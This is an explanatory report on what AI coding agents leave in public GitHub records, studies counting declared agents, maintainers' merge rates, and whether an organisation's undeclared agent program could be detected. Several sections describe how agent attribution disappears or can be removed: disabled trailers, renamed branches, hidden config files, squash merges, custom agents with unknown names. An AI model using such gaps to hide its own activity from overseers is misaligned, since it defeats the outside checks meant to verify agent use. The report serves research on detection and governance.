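# AI agents' pull requests, commits and bug reports on public code platforms, and whether they could reveal an undeclared agent program

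## How changes and bug reports reach a public project, and what an AI agent leaves in the record

Anyone may read the code of open-source software and, within the terms of its licence, reuse and change it. Most open-source projects are kept on a code host, a website that stores a project's files with their full history and lets people propose and discuss changes. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the most widely used. Since 2024, coding agents have contributed to projects there. A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task over many steps, editing files and running commands with little human input. Agents now write changes to public projects and draft reports of security flaws, some under their own names and many under a person's.

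Code hosts keep an unusually detailed public record, so researchers can count agents and compare what happens to their work. It is harder to tell whether the same record could expose an organisation that secretly runs autonomous agents. This matters because some proposals for governing AI would let developers build AI tools but not autonomous agents. Anyone checking such a rule could hardly rely on developers' own statements, and would need signs visible from outside.

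### Code completion and coding agents

Most programmers first used AI for code completion, where the editor suggests the rest of a line or block and the programmer accepts or ignores it. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) places this at one end of a scale. Completion works on tokens and lines and has no autonomy. Chat-style assistants produce whole functions or files when a person asks. Agents take on a feature or ticket, plan the work, carry it out and check the result.

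Code completion is hard for an outside observer to detect because it happens inside the editor, before anything enters the project's history, and an accepted suggestion looks like typed code. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, consider it "essentially impossible" to tell from a repository (a project's store of files and history) whether its developers used completion. Agents are easier to see because they often do the record-keeping as well as the coding.

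To run an AI agent, a program sends a language model the task description. The model replies with text that may contain requests to use tools, such as reading a file, editing it or running the tests. The program carries out those requests, sometimes after asking the user's permission, adds the results to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model's reply indicates that the task is complete. One of the tools is usually a command line, which the agent can use to save its work to the project's history and send it to the host.

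What an agent leaves in the record also depends on where it runs. GitHub sells several products under the name Copilot. One is a command-line version that works in a directory on the developer's machine and asks permission for its actions. Another is a cloud agent that runs on GitHub.com and, according to GitHub, can take a task from a discussion thread, study the project, draw up a plan and make the changes on its own. A developer who runs the command-line version sends the result to the host through their own account, while the cloud agent leaves Copilot's name on nearly everything it does.

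### One change, from edit to merge

Suppose a date library crashes on 29 February, and a developer tells an agent on their laptop to fix it. The agent searches the code, edits two files, runs the tests, finds a failure and edits again. The developer's instruction, the searches, the test runs, the failed attempt and any correction the developer typed along the way all stay on the laptop or with the agent's vendor, where the public can't see them.

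The public record starts with a commit, a recorded set of changes to a project's files with a named author, a date and a message. Git, the program that keeps the history on GitHub and most other hosts, stores two identities in each commit: the author, who wrote the change, and the committer, who entered it into the history. Both are plain text. According to Git's documentation, the names and email addresses come from the user's own settings, which environment variables can override. Git's manual page for the command that creates a commit also lists options for setting a different author and date. So the author, email address and time are self-reported, and an agent with a command line can fill them in as freely as a person can.

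Many agents leave their name in the commit message. A co-author trailer is a line at the end of the message that credits a second author. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds one by default, and Anthropic's settings reference lists an option to remove it. Codex, OpenAI's agent, has a similar default, though users can reword the line or switch it off. In *Codex CLI Commit Attribution*, Vaughan (2026) recommends the line as an audit trail for regulated companies. Robbes and colleagues found projects whose written instructions forbid the agent ever to sign commits. Those instructions were public, so they still pointed to the use of an agent.

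A trailer can also credit an AI tool that wasn't used. In March 2026 VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, gained a setting, off by default, that credits Copilot as co-author. Developers later found Copilot credited on commits they had written without it, and some of them had Copilot's chat features turned off, according to TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow*. It's FOSS traced the false credits to a one-line change, merged on 16 April without a release note, that switched the default to the broadest option. Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119. Counts of Copilot trailers from those weeks therefore include some commits written without Copilot.

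The agent or the developer then pushes the commits, which sends them from the laptop to the host. Git accepts any name on a commit, but GitHub accepts a push only from someone with valid credentials. GitHub's *Using the activity view to see changes to a repository* describes a page that links each push, merge and branch change to an authenticated user and a time. Before GitHub added this page in 2023, people had to contact its support staff to see pushes to a repository, according to GitHub's *View repository pushes on the new activity view* (2023). Now anyone with read access can see them, which for a public project means everyone. Programs can read much of the same information from a public feed of events, which lists the account, repository, branch and time of each push. For some events, GitHub also records whether the action came from a user or a deploy key, which is a credential that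 gives a machine access to a repository.

A pushed commit is therefore linked to two identities, the email address written in it and the account that pushed it, and these can differ. GitHub's *Troubleshooting commits* explains that GitHub chooses which profile to show beside a commit by matching the commit's email address to the addresses on its accounts. Someone who enters another person's address in their Git settings gets that person's profile on the commit, but no access to that person's projects. The push record still shows the account that sent it.

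A cryptographic signature is some evidence of who made a commit. A developer can sign a commit with a private key, and GitHub then checks the signature and labels the commit "Verified". It also stores a record of the check, with a time that nobody can edit afterwards, according to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*. Signing is optional, and an unsigned commit normally has no label. GitHub marks unsigned commits "Unverified" only for users who turn on vigilant mode (GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits*). A valid signature shows that someone or something held the key, but not whether that was an agent. An agent working on a developer's laptop may well be able to use the developer's key and password.

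The commits arrive on a branch, a separate line of development that leaves the main version unchanged. Several agents start their branch names with a fixed prefix, such as "codex/" for Codex, "copilot/" for Copilot and "cursor/" for Cursor (an AI code editor with its own agent). Li and colleagues built much of their dataset by searching for these prefixes, but a developer can evade this search by renaming the branch.

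From the branch the agent or the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the project, which its maintainers review and then merge or close. Maintainers are the people with the right to accept or refuse changes. A pull request has more for a stranger to read than a commit does:

- the account that opened it, with the time
- its title and description, which agents tend to write at length
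- the branch name and any labels, such as the "codex" label on many of Codex's pull requests
- the commits inside it, with every changed line
- comments, reviews and the final decision, each with an account and a time

The account that opens a pull request may belong to a person or to an app. Devin, an agent from the company Cognition, uses an account that GitHub tags as a bot, so a single search finds its pull requests. Other agents use the account of whoever started the task. How much of the work appears in the pull request also depends on the product. Robbes and colleagues report that Codex mostly revises in private before opening a pull request, while Copilot opens a draft early and takes corrections in public comments. In October 2025, Codex's pull requests linked to a full log of the agent's session, but only someone logged in to OpenAI's servers with the right permissions could open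 it.

If the maintainers accept the fix to the date library, they merge it, which adds the changes to the main version and records who merged them and when. But one of GitHub's merge methods, "rebase and merge", adds modified copies of the commits, and these copies lack the originals' verified signatures.

GitHub designed Copilot's cloud agent to leave a detailed record. It signs the agent's commits, which list Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. A person can type Copilot's name into the author field but cannot produce that signature. The agent can push only to one branch, and a human has to review and merge the result. Since March 2026, each commit message has also linked to the log of the session that produced it, as GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced. The record is less clear when customers set the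 agent to run on a schedule or in response to events, with nobody starting each task. GitHub attributes the resulting pull requests to the person who set up the automation, so the account name alone would suggest a human contributor.

### Configuration files

Agents also leave marks outside commits, such as configuration files, which give a coding agent its instructions or settings for a project. Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md, and many agents now read AGENTS.md, which began as Codex's file. These files may describe the project's structure, list commands for running the tests, or set out which actions the agent may take without asking. Developers write some of them and agents generate others.

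A configuration file is weaker evidence than a trailer. It shows that someone prepared the project for an agent at least once, but not which changes the agent made. File names can also mislead. Aider, an open-source agent, often takes its guidance from a file called CONVENTIONS.md, but so many projects use that name for advice to human programmers that Robbes and colleagues dropped it from their search.

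Many of these files never become public. According to Anthropic's documentation, a settings file in a project folder reaches other people only if the developer commits it, and Claude Code automatically keeps its personal settings file out of commits. Robbes and colleagues estimate that a fifth of projects with agent files exclude all of them from the shared history. They could detect this because the exclusions were listed in .gitignore, a usually public file that tells Git what to leave out. If a developer puts the same exclusions in a private list on their own machine, neither the files nor the exclusions appear in the public project.

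### Issues and private security reports

Many contributions contain no code. An issue is a public thread on a project's page in which someone reports a bug or asks for a feature. It shows the account that opened it, the time, the text and the replies. If a person asks a chatbot to write up a bug and pastes in the answer, the only trace of the chatbot is the style of the prose. When a developer assigns an issue to an agent, the text of the issue becomes the agent's instruction, so a stranger can read what the agent was asked to do, which commits don't show.

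Security flaws are usually reported in private, because a public report would give attackers the details before a fix existed. Most established projects ask for these reports by email, through a form on the host or through a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people who report genuine flaws. The reporter's identity, the text and the maintainers' verdict then stay private. If the flaw is real, outsiders eventually see a fix and perhaps a published advisory, but otherwise they usually see nothing. Large numbers of false reports written with AI could therefore occupy a project's volunteers for months and leave almost no trace on its public page. Outsiders know about such reports mostly from maintainers who chose to publish their own records.

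### Declared agents, undeclared use and undeclared programs

A declared agent is one whose part in a contribution shows in the public record, through an account, label, branch name, message or plain statement. Copilot's cloud agent is declared, and so is a Claude Code session that leaves the default commit trailer in place, even if the developer never thought about declaring anything.

Undeclared use means that a person works with a commercial agent and the record does not show it. They may have switched off the trailer, or they may make commits by hand, so the agent never adds one. Neither requires an intent to hide the agent. More than 40% of the projects in which Robbes and colleagues found signs of agents had no signs in their commits. Some of those projects may have tried an agent and dropped it, so the figure is a poor estimate of how much undeclared work there is, but it does show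 that a missing trailer is weak evidence that no agent was used.

An undeclared agent program is an organisation's sustained, undisclosed operation of autonomous agents. Its individual commits might look identical to those of a developer who uses an AI agent with the attribution trailer turned off. The program differs from that developer's work in who controls the accounts, how many agents are running, for how long and with how much human direction, but a single commit doesn't contain these facts. The evidence on detection bears on whether many commits together could reveal them.

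### How to judge a detector

Claims about detecting AI work depend on four numbers, which the example of a parcel depot can illustrate. Suppose 10,000 parcels pass through in a day and 100 of them contain a forbidden battery. The base rate, meaning the share of examined items that are of the kind being sought, is 1%. A scanner flags 90 of the 100 parcels with batteries and 495 of the 9,900 without them.

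The scanner's recall, the share of true cases that it flags, is 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of other items that it flags, is 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are true cases, is only about 15%, because staff have to open 585 parcels and only 90 contain a battery.

At a depot where 2,000 of the 10,000 parcels contain batteries, the same scanner flags 1,800 of those and 400 of the 8,000 harmless ones. Its precision rises to about 82% only because batteries are more common there. A developer who tests a detector on a collection that is half AI-written and half human can therefore honestly report high precision, even though most of the detector's flags could be wrong where AI-written text is rare.

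## Counts of declared agents from pull requests, commits and configuration files

Researchers count declared agents by searching public records for the names that agents leave there. The agents they find depend largely on which records they search. OpenAI's Codex dominates a count of pull requests but is nearly absent from a count of commits, and the reverse is true of Claude Code. Any total is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers searched.

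### Pull requests: the AIDev dataset

Li and colleagues built AIDev, a collection of pull requests by five agents, by searching GitHub for markers of each agent. They identified Codex, Copilot and Cursor by branch prefix, Devin by its bot account, and Claude Code by the phrase "Co-Authored-By: Claude" in the pull request's text. For Copilot, they also checked that the account was Copilot's own. To exclude unrelated matches, they ignored pull requests made before the agent's release, or before January 2025 if they couldn't find a release date.

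Li, Zhang and Hassan first collected 456,535 pull requests, up to 22 June 2025. In *AIDev* (2026), they extended the collection to 1 August 2025, bringing it to 932,791 pull requests from 72,189 developers in 116,211 repositories. Codex accounted for most of the growth. Studies of how maintainers treat agents' pull requests use this dataset, as do some classifiers meant to recognise such pull requests. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (October 2026) still samples from it. Much of what researchers know about agents' pull requests is therefore based on data from the first seven months of 2025.

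Only 33,596 of AIDev's 932,791 pull requests, under 4%, belong to the 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (a star is a GitHub user's bookmark, which researchers use as a rough measure of popularity). The ranking of agents also changes with popularity. In the first collection, Codex opened 90% of all the pull requests but only 38% of those in repositories with at least 500 stars, where Devin opened slightly more. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* uses only the more popular repositories because the full set includes abandoned and single-author ones. AIDev's total therefore mostly counts pull requests in small projects, many of which may belong to the people using the agents.

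Few of the pull requests come from an agent's own account. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) notes that Codex, Cursor and Claude Code all use the account of the developer who started them. These three opened about 91% of the pull requests in AIDev, and a branch name or a line of text marks those pull requests as an agent's.

### Projects that show any trace of an agent

A count of pull requests doesn't show how many projects use agents. Robbes and his coauthors set out to measure that with search rules for file names, commit authors and co-authors, branch prefixes, and pull request labels. When they tried the rules in GitHub's own search on 20 October 2025, they got about 2.7 million commits that credited Anthropic's address, 2.1 million matches for branches beginning "codex/" and 110,000 files named CLAUDE.md. They treat these counts as approximate, because one project can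 match many times and some matches are wrong.

To estimate adoption properly, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, expanded the list to 196 rules covering 63 agents and applied it to a fixed sample of 128,018 GitHub projects. Each project was recently active and had at least 10 stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. The sample excluded forks, which are copies of a project under another account. Their two estimates of the share of these projects that had adopted a coding agent in February 2026 were 22.20% and 28.66%.

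The lower estimate is 28,418 projects with visible traces of agents. Of these, 12,861 contained agent files, 2,606 mentioned such files only in their .gitignore lists, and 12,951 had no agent files but did have commits or pull requests that named an agent.

The higher estimate tries to account for projects that used agents but show neither agent files nor commits naming an agent. Among the 15,467 projects with some sign of agent files, 61.03% also had commits that named an agent. The researchers assumed that the same share of agent-using projects without agent files would have such commits. They found 12,951 projects with these commits but no agent files, which would put the true number of agent-using projects without files at about 21,220. Adding the 15,467 gives 36,687 projects, or 28.66%.

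They describe this as a very rough approximation, and the assumption could be wrong in either direction. Projects that set up an agent and then dropped it would make the correction too large. But developers who keep agent files out of a project may also be more likely than most to switch off the commit trailer, which would make the correction too small.

The traces that Robbes and colleagues found were mostly genuine. Two of the researchers checked each of roughly 400 files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests that the rules had flagged. After discussion, they counted eight clear false positives among the commits, one among the pull requests and none among the files. They also counted 34 borderline cases, such as files that instructed an agent to review code rather than write it.

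*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 26.46% to 32.89% of a sample of GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by early April 2026. In October 2025, Robbes and colleagues had put adoption at 15% to 19% in the same sample, which was then slightly larger. Among 12,794 projects started after the end of August 2025, the 2026 paper estimates adoption at 71.83% to 76.15%. In 41.2% of these new projects with agent files, agents had a recorded part in more than a fifth of all commits since adoption, compared with 21.1% of the older ones.

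The figure for new projects probably overstates how common agents are in new projects generally. To enter the sample, a project had to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code within about seven months, which is easier with agents. Robbes and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Many of the new projects are also tools for AI agents, whose developers probably use agents.

### Four kinds of trace across 180 million repositories

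Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched a much larger collection. They used World of Code, a research archive of Git histories from more than 180 million repositories on GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and other hosts. Their snapshots of the archive date from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026. They sorted agents by the main trace each one leaves:

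- Bot account: the agent commits under its own name and email address, so an exact search for the address finds it. OpenHands, an open-source agent, works this way.
- Message signature: the commit message contains a standard text. Replit, an online coding service, writes "Generated by Replit".
- Author-name suffix: the developer remains the author but the agent's name follows theirs. Aider adds "(aider)".
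- Configuration file only: the agent's name appears in few or no commits, so a file such as .cursorrules is the main evidence. They put Cursor and the ordinary editor version of Copilot in this group.

An agent's count can vary widely with the kind of trace used to find it. In the December 2024 snapshot, the whole archive held four configuration files for Aider, but 355 developers had made 25,215 commits with Aider's suffix. Copilot's instruction file appeared in 92,276 projects, but fewer than 0.5% of commits included Copilot's name.

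Claude Code has the largest gap between the bot-account count and the combined total. In the October 2025 snapshot, the bot-account search found 28,154 commits with Anthropic's address in the author field. A search of commit messages for Claude's co-author trailer or the line "Generated with Claude Code" found about 822,000 more, for a total of 850,157. The bot-account search found only 3.3% of that total because Claude Code normally commits in the developer's name and credits itself in the message.

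This thirtyfold gap measures what a researcher misses by searching only for bot accounts. Khosravani and Mockus present it as a warning about earlier counts, which they say relied on one kind of trace each. That criticism fits AIDev, whose search for Claude Code used a single phrase in pull requests. It doesn't fit *Agentic Much?*, which they describe as a study of pull requests by bots, because its rules also covered files and co-author trailers.

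Even the combined search may have found only a minority of Claude Code's commits. In the same month, Robbes and colleagues used GitHub's own search and found about 2.7 million commits crediting Anthropic's address, more than three times as many as the combined search. Part of the difference could be because Khosravani and Mockus count a commit once even if several forks contain it, and because their archive is missing some recent commits.

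### Why pull requests and commits show different agents

Khosravani and Mockus compare their commit counts with AIDev's pull requests. AIDev stops at 1 August 2025 and the commits run into the autumn, but a few months can't explain such large differences.

| Agent | Account that opens its pull requests | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in World of Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | the developer's | 814,522 | 843 |
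| Copilot's cloud agent | its own | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | the developer's | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | its own | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | the developer's | 5,137 | 850,157 |

The same contrast appears in the repositories where each agent was found. Over AIDev's period, Khosravani and Mockus's commit search found Claude Code in 7,102 repositories, compared with 1,915 in AIDev. AIDev missed 79% of the repositories that the commit search found. For Codex, the commit search found 37 of AIDev's 84,704 repositories. Devin leaves its name in both commits and pull requests, and both methods found it in 3,657 of the same repositories.

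Part of the reason is that a developer at a command line can tell Claude Code to commit straight to a project without a pull request, whereas Codex usually works on a branch and then opens a pull request. According to Robbes and colleagues, Claude Code's own workflow did not include pull requests until 29 September 2025, two months after AIDev's cut-off.

Khosravani and Mockus add a second cause, the squash merge. Suppose the agent that fixed the date library made four commits on its branch, each with a trailer. An ordinary merge adds all four to the main version's history with their messages intact. In a squash merge, the host combines them into one new commit with a new message, and the trailers survive only if that message repeats them. The branch name doesn't carry over, because it isn't part of a commit. The main history may then show one commit with no sign of an agent, although the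 pull request's page still shows the branch, the label and the original commits.

Khosravani and Mockus's April 2026 snapshot has only 731 commits by Codex. Squash merges lose information, but they probably explain less of this near absence than Khosravani and Mockus suggest, and the two don't report how many of Codex's pull requests maintainers squashed. In 2025 Codex mostly put its name on the branch and the label, and the October search by Robbes and colleagues found only 305 commits crediting its address. Most of its commits therefore had no attribution for a squash merge to erase. Codex now credits itself in commits by default, but Khosravani and Mockus searched only for "Generated by Codex" and "codex-cli", which would miss a co-author trailer worded differently. That may be one reason their count is so low.

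Cursor's count of zero also results from how the study searched. Khosravani and Mockus guessed that Cursor might add "[cursor]" to author names, found no examples and recorded no commits. A GitHub search in October 2025 had returned about 40,700 commits that credited the address of Cursor's agent.

*Agentic Much?* handles squash merges by starting from the pull request. If its branch or label names an agent, the method also counts the commit produced by the merge as AI-assisted. This recovers attribution that the commit has lost, but a squashed commit may also contain a person's work, which the method counts as the agent's. Robbes and colleagues accepted and documented this error.

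Agents' work also looks different depending on whether researchers count pull requests or commits. In AIDev, 43.0% of agents' pull requests add features, compared with 29.4% of people's. Words such as "fix" appear in 55.4% of Claude Code's commits, against 41.8% of human commits in the same projects. Devin appears in both records and shows the same split, which suggests the difference isn't only due to people using Codex and Claude Code for different work. Features make up 45% of Devin's pull requests and 21% of its commits, while fixes make up 27% of its pull requests and 46% of its commits. Those samples come from different repositories, so the comparison isn't exact. Khosravani and Mockus conclude that the way people deploy an agent matters more than the product itself, and the Devin figures support them.

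### How far the totals can be trusted

To test their searches, Khosravani and Mockus checked 495 matches by hand. The table shows the precision they found for each kind of trace.

| Trace | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account | 100% | 100% |
| Message signature | 75.0% | 90.5% |
| Author-name suffix | 78.9% | 86.8% |
| Configuration file | not measured | 92.0% |

The samples are small. The 75.0% comes from 80 matches, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 83%. Some errors came from people named Claude. Others came from badly chosen search terms, which the researchers then corrected. For example, a search for "codex" anywhere in a message had caught commits that only mentioned something called Codex. For configuration files, the 92.0% is the share that were meant for the agent, whether or not anyone used it. Of the 21,078 projects with Claude's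 files in April 2026, 63.6% also had commits that credited Claude.

Researchers can check precision by looking at the items a search found, but measuring recall requires a full list of the commits that agents helped write, and no such list exists. Khosravani and Mockus therefore call their total a lower bound, which is strictly true only if they missed more commits than they wrongly included. This is very likely for Claude Code, because developers can easily remove the trailer, but a search with 75% precision can also overcount an agent. Even an accurate match may falsely credit an agent, as with the Copilot trailers that VS Code added to commits in the spring of 2026.

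A correctly matched commit may also contain little of the agent's work. Khosravani and Mockus judged that an agent had written 139 of the 146 correct message-signature matches, and that the other 7 were human commits with an agent's trailer attached. This judgement is less reliable than the precision figures, because the text of a commit rarely shows who wrote which lines. They advise reading the counts as commits that an agent touched.

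The paper reports 315,426 projects with at least one commit attributed to an AI agent between December 2025 and April 2026. Within those projects, agents' share of all commits, excluding ordinary bots such as automatic dependency updaters, rose from 1.6% in December to 6.7% in March. The share for open source as a whole would be lower, because the calculation leaves out every project with no detected agent. Some of the rise also comes from how the projects were chosen. A project that first used an agent in March is also counted in December, when it could add only commits without an agent's name. The rise to 6.7% therefore reflects new users as well as heavier use by existing ones, and the paper doesn't separate the two.

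Comparisons between snapshots are even less reliable. Each new snapshot covers more repositories than the last, and each is missing some of the latest commits, so a total may rise because coverage improved. Khosravani and Mockus report that the April snapshot shares no commits with the October one and covers only five months. Yet the April totals for Claude Code, Jules (Google's agent), Replit and Aider are all within about 4% of their October totals, most of which cover a longer period. Claude Code, for example, has 850,157 commits in the October snapshot and 886,122 in the April one. Khosravani and Mockus also label both sets of counts cumulative, so it is unclear how many of the April commits are new. Claude Code reportedly made half of all agent commits in the April snapshot, but that share covers only eight agents and leaves out Copilot, which had the most commits in the October snapshot.

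Counts of configuration files can mislead because they mix different units. Khosravani and Mockus report 888,177 occurrences of Claude's files in April 2026, which correspond to 386,496 distinct versions in 21,078 projects. Versions outnumber projects because Git stores a new one whenever someone edits a file, and one project had 5,820 versions. For Copilot, 92,276 appears in one place as a number of projects and in another as a number of file versions, so the reported rise to 211,166 may compare projects with files.

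### What the counts say about undeclared agents

Most of the agent activity these studies count is visible because developers kept a product's default settings. The totals cover people who had no reason to hide the agent or never thought about it, and they set no upper limit on how many others hid one.

Researchers have little choice but to treat pull requests without signs of an agent as human. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) examined 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories and found signs of an agent in 18,375. They call the other 95,759 human-authored, but caution that this group is "primarily rather than exclusively" human. If many of those pull requests involved agents, comparing the two groups would tend to understate how much agent and human pull requests differ.

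The size of commits without a detected agent suggests that they include a good deal of agent work. In the older projects studied by Robbes and colleagues, the median commit of this kind added 10 lines. In the new projects it added 29, close to the 30 lines of a typical AI-assisted commit in the older ones. The researchers consider it implausible that people suddenly began to write commits almost three times as large, and suspect that agents wrote many of those in the new projects.

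That explanation is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't establish it. A project in its first months is mostly new code, so its commits may well be bigger whoever writes them. Young projects from before 2024 would be a better comparison, but the study doesn't include any. Robbes and colleagues say the explanation needs further study to be confirmed.

An organisation that wanted to run agents without declaring them would be even harder to find by these methods. All the searches depend on names that somebody has already listed, such as an email address, a branch prefix or a file name. If an organisation built its own agent program, its names would not be on the list, and if it used a commercial agent, it could remove the name. The search would then return nothing, but the case of Cursor shows that an empty result is weak evidence that no agents are in use.

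Widespread declared use makes an undeclared program harder to detect. If agents are visibly used in more than a quarter of established projects and most of the new, active ones, they are probably also used without visible traces in many others, for ordinary reasons. An undeclared AI-written commit would therefore not be unusual. High volume isn't a clear sign either, because Robbes and colleagues found one individual with agent traces in 110 new repositories, more than Microsoft had.

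Declared contributions can still help researchers search for undeclared agents. Hundreds of thousands of contributions are labelled with an agent's name, and researchers can use them to learn how each agent writes descriptions or divides up its changes, then look for unlabelled work that resembles it. Robbes and colleagues proposed using the labelled data to train and test such detectors, though they expected an arms race because the models keep changing.

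## What happens to agents' pull requests in review

Most studies that compare declared agents' pull requests with people's find that maintainers merge a smaller share of the agents'. The gap ranges from almost nothing to about 40 percentage points, depending on the agent, the projects and how the researchers counted. It is a poor measure of quality because the person who ran the agent often decides whether to merge its pull request.

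### Merge rates

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) made the closest comparison of agent and human pull requests in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*. They collected pull requests whose descriptions contained "Generated with Claude Code", opened in projects with at least 10 stars between the tool's release on 24 February 2025 and 30 April 2025. They drew an equal number of human pull requests by the same people in the same projects, going back as far as April 2024 where necessary. This gave 567 of each kind in 157 projects.

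Maintainers merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones, a statistically significant difference. Of the merged pull requests, 54.9% of Claude Code's and 58.5% of the humans' contained a single commit, which the researchers count as acceptance without revision. This smaller difference could easily be due to chance. The median time to merge was just over an hour for both groups.

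Because the same people appear in both groups, differences in reputation or skill can't explain the gap. But the researchers dropped 176 Claude Code pull requests that had no matching human ones, so the sample probably leaves out many people who worked almost entirely through the agent. The single-commit test is also crude, because a developer can correct an agent repeatedly before pushing one commit, and a second commit may be the agent's own work. Of the 214 merged pull requests with later commits, 41.1% had Claude's trailer on at least one of those commits. Nearly half of the 214 needed bug fixes, but the researchers didn't classify revisions to the human pull requests in the same way, so it is unclear whether that is unusual.

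The first AIDev paper gives much lower rates. Li and colleagues compared 7,122 agent pull requests with about 6,600 human ones, all from the same group of projects with at least 500 stars, up to June 2025. Maintainers had accepted 76.8% of the human pull requests, 65.3% of Codex's, 52.5% of Claude Code's, 51.4% of Cursor's, 48.9% of Devin's and 38.2% of Copilot's.

These are shares of all pull requests, including those still open when the researchers collected the data. Nearly 30% of Copilot's were still open, compared with 7% of the human ones. Among closed pull requests, the figures are about 83% for people, 75% for Codex, 71% for Cursor, 62% for Claude Code, 54% for Copilot and 50% for Devin. The agents' figures are still lower, but Copilot's gap with people shrinks from 39 points to 28.

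Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, counted only closed pull requests in a later version of AIDev and found a gap of six points. Codex opened about two-thirds of the agents' pull requests in their sample, so the result mostly describes Codex. Some of the agents' pull requests also came from less popular projects than the human ones did.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) followed 489 Python projects until 20 November 2025. It used a statistical model that gives each project its own baseline merge rate to estimate how likely each agent's pull requests were to be merged in a typical project.

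| Study | Agents and period | Human comparison group | Agents' merge rate | Human merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | Claude Code, February to April 2025 | same authors, same projects | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Li and colleagues | five agents, to June 2025 | same group of popular projects | 38.2% (Copilot) to 65.3% (Codex), counting open ones | 76.8%, counting open ones |
| Pham and Ghaleb | five agents, to July 2025 | the human sample from AIDev | 76.8% | 82.8% |
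| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | five agents, to November 2025 | same Python projects | 43.0% (Devin) to 84.3% (Claude Code), modelled | about 85%, not modelled |

The mix of projects can change which agent has the higher merge rate. In the raw data that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues collected, maintainers merged 90% of Codex's closed pull requests and 76% of Claude Code's. Their model estimates 73.5% for Codex and 84.3% for Claude Code, probably because it stops a few projects with many merged Codex pull requests from dominating the average. The difference between these estimates isn't statistically significant, and Claude Code's is based on only 191 pull requests in 22 projects.

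None of these four studies covers an agent or model released in 2026. Watanabe and colleagues' sample ends before Anthropic released Claude 4. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues looked for improvement over time and found no consistent trend. Merge rates rose for Claude Code and Copilot but fell for Codex and Cursor.

### How quickly and how closely people review

In Li and colleagues' data, the median time to merge for accepted pull requests was 18 minutes for Codex, 3.9 hours for humans and 17.2 hours for Copilot. Copilot finishes half of its jobs within 13 minutes, so its working time doesn't explain the 17.2-hour median. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests merge several times faster than people's, with less discussion per line of code, though the speed gap is narrowing.

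A fast merge may mean that the change was simple and obviously right, or that nobody looked at it closely, and the public record often doesn't show which. Li and colleagues found no explicit review on 58.2% of agents' pull requests and 75.3% of human ones. Agents' pull requests were therefore explicitly reviewed more often, but more than half of the difference comes from bots, including AI reviewers, which took part in reviewing 20.1% of all agents' pull requests and 10.0% of all human ones.

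AI reviewers don't seem to be a substitute for interested people. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) compares pull requests that received comments but no formal decision. Maintainers merged 45.20% of the 281 with comments only from AI reviewers and 68.37% of the 1,176 with comments only from people. The paper attributes the difference to human involvement. Lack of interest could also explain it, since a pull request that no maintainer wants may attract only automatic comments.

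### Why maintainers close agents' pull requests

Several studies from 2026 sorted rejected pull requests by hand to find the causes, but many of the pull requests had no recorded explanation. Watanabe and colleagues found none for 64.1% of their 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) reports the same for 67.9% of a sample covering five agents and human contributors, and *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) for 33.1% of 353.

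*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) classifies 38% of 600 rejected pull requests as abandoned by reviewers, meaning that no person meaningfully engaged with them. These pull requests often sat in silence for a long time or were closed automatically. Another study could label a silent closure "unknown" instead of "abandoned", so percentages from different studies can't be compared directly. Abandonment is also weak evidence about the code, because the maintainers may never have read it.

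When a cause is visible, it is often technical. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, 17% of the 600 failed automated builds or tests. Of the 326 attempted bug fixes in *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), 18.1% failed tests and another 15.3% were wrong or incomplete. In the sample of 353, 35.7% showed some technical failure, such as a failed check or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work.

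Another 31.2% of the 353 pull requests were closed for workflow reasons, because someone had already made the same change, a newer version had replaced the pull request, or it was only a test. Watanabe and colleagues found five that developers had opened just to run a project's automatic checks. Counting these closures as failures makes an agent look worse than it was.

Some pull requests are rejected because of problems with the service that runs the agent. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), which uses AIDev, attributes 23 rejections to such problems, including a Copilot session that stopped when it reached its limit on model requests. Agents can also stop responding after a person replies, but *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found this in only 3.8% of rejected pull requests with human feedback.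 Agents were most likely to do this on large changes across many files, submitted without a plan.

*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* also lists seven rejection reasons that appeared only for agents, including oversized pull requests and a lack of confidence in AI-written code. People send oversized pull requests too, so that reason may be missing from the human group only because the sample was small. Distrust of AI is more specific to agents, but maintainers rarely state it. It accounts for one of the 92 rejections in Watanabe and colleagues' sample, though it may also explain some of the rejections for which no reason was given.

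### Security changes, tests and later repairs

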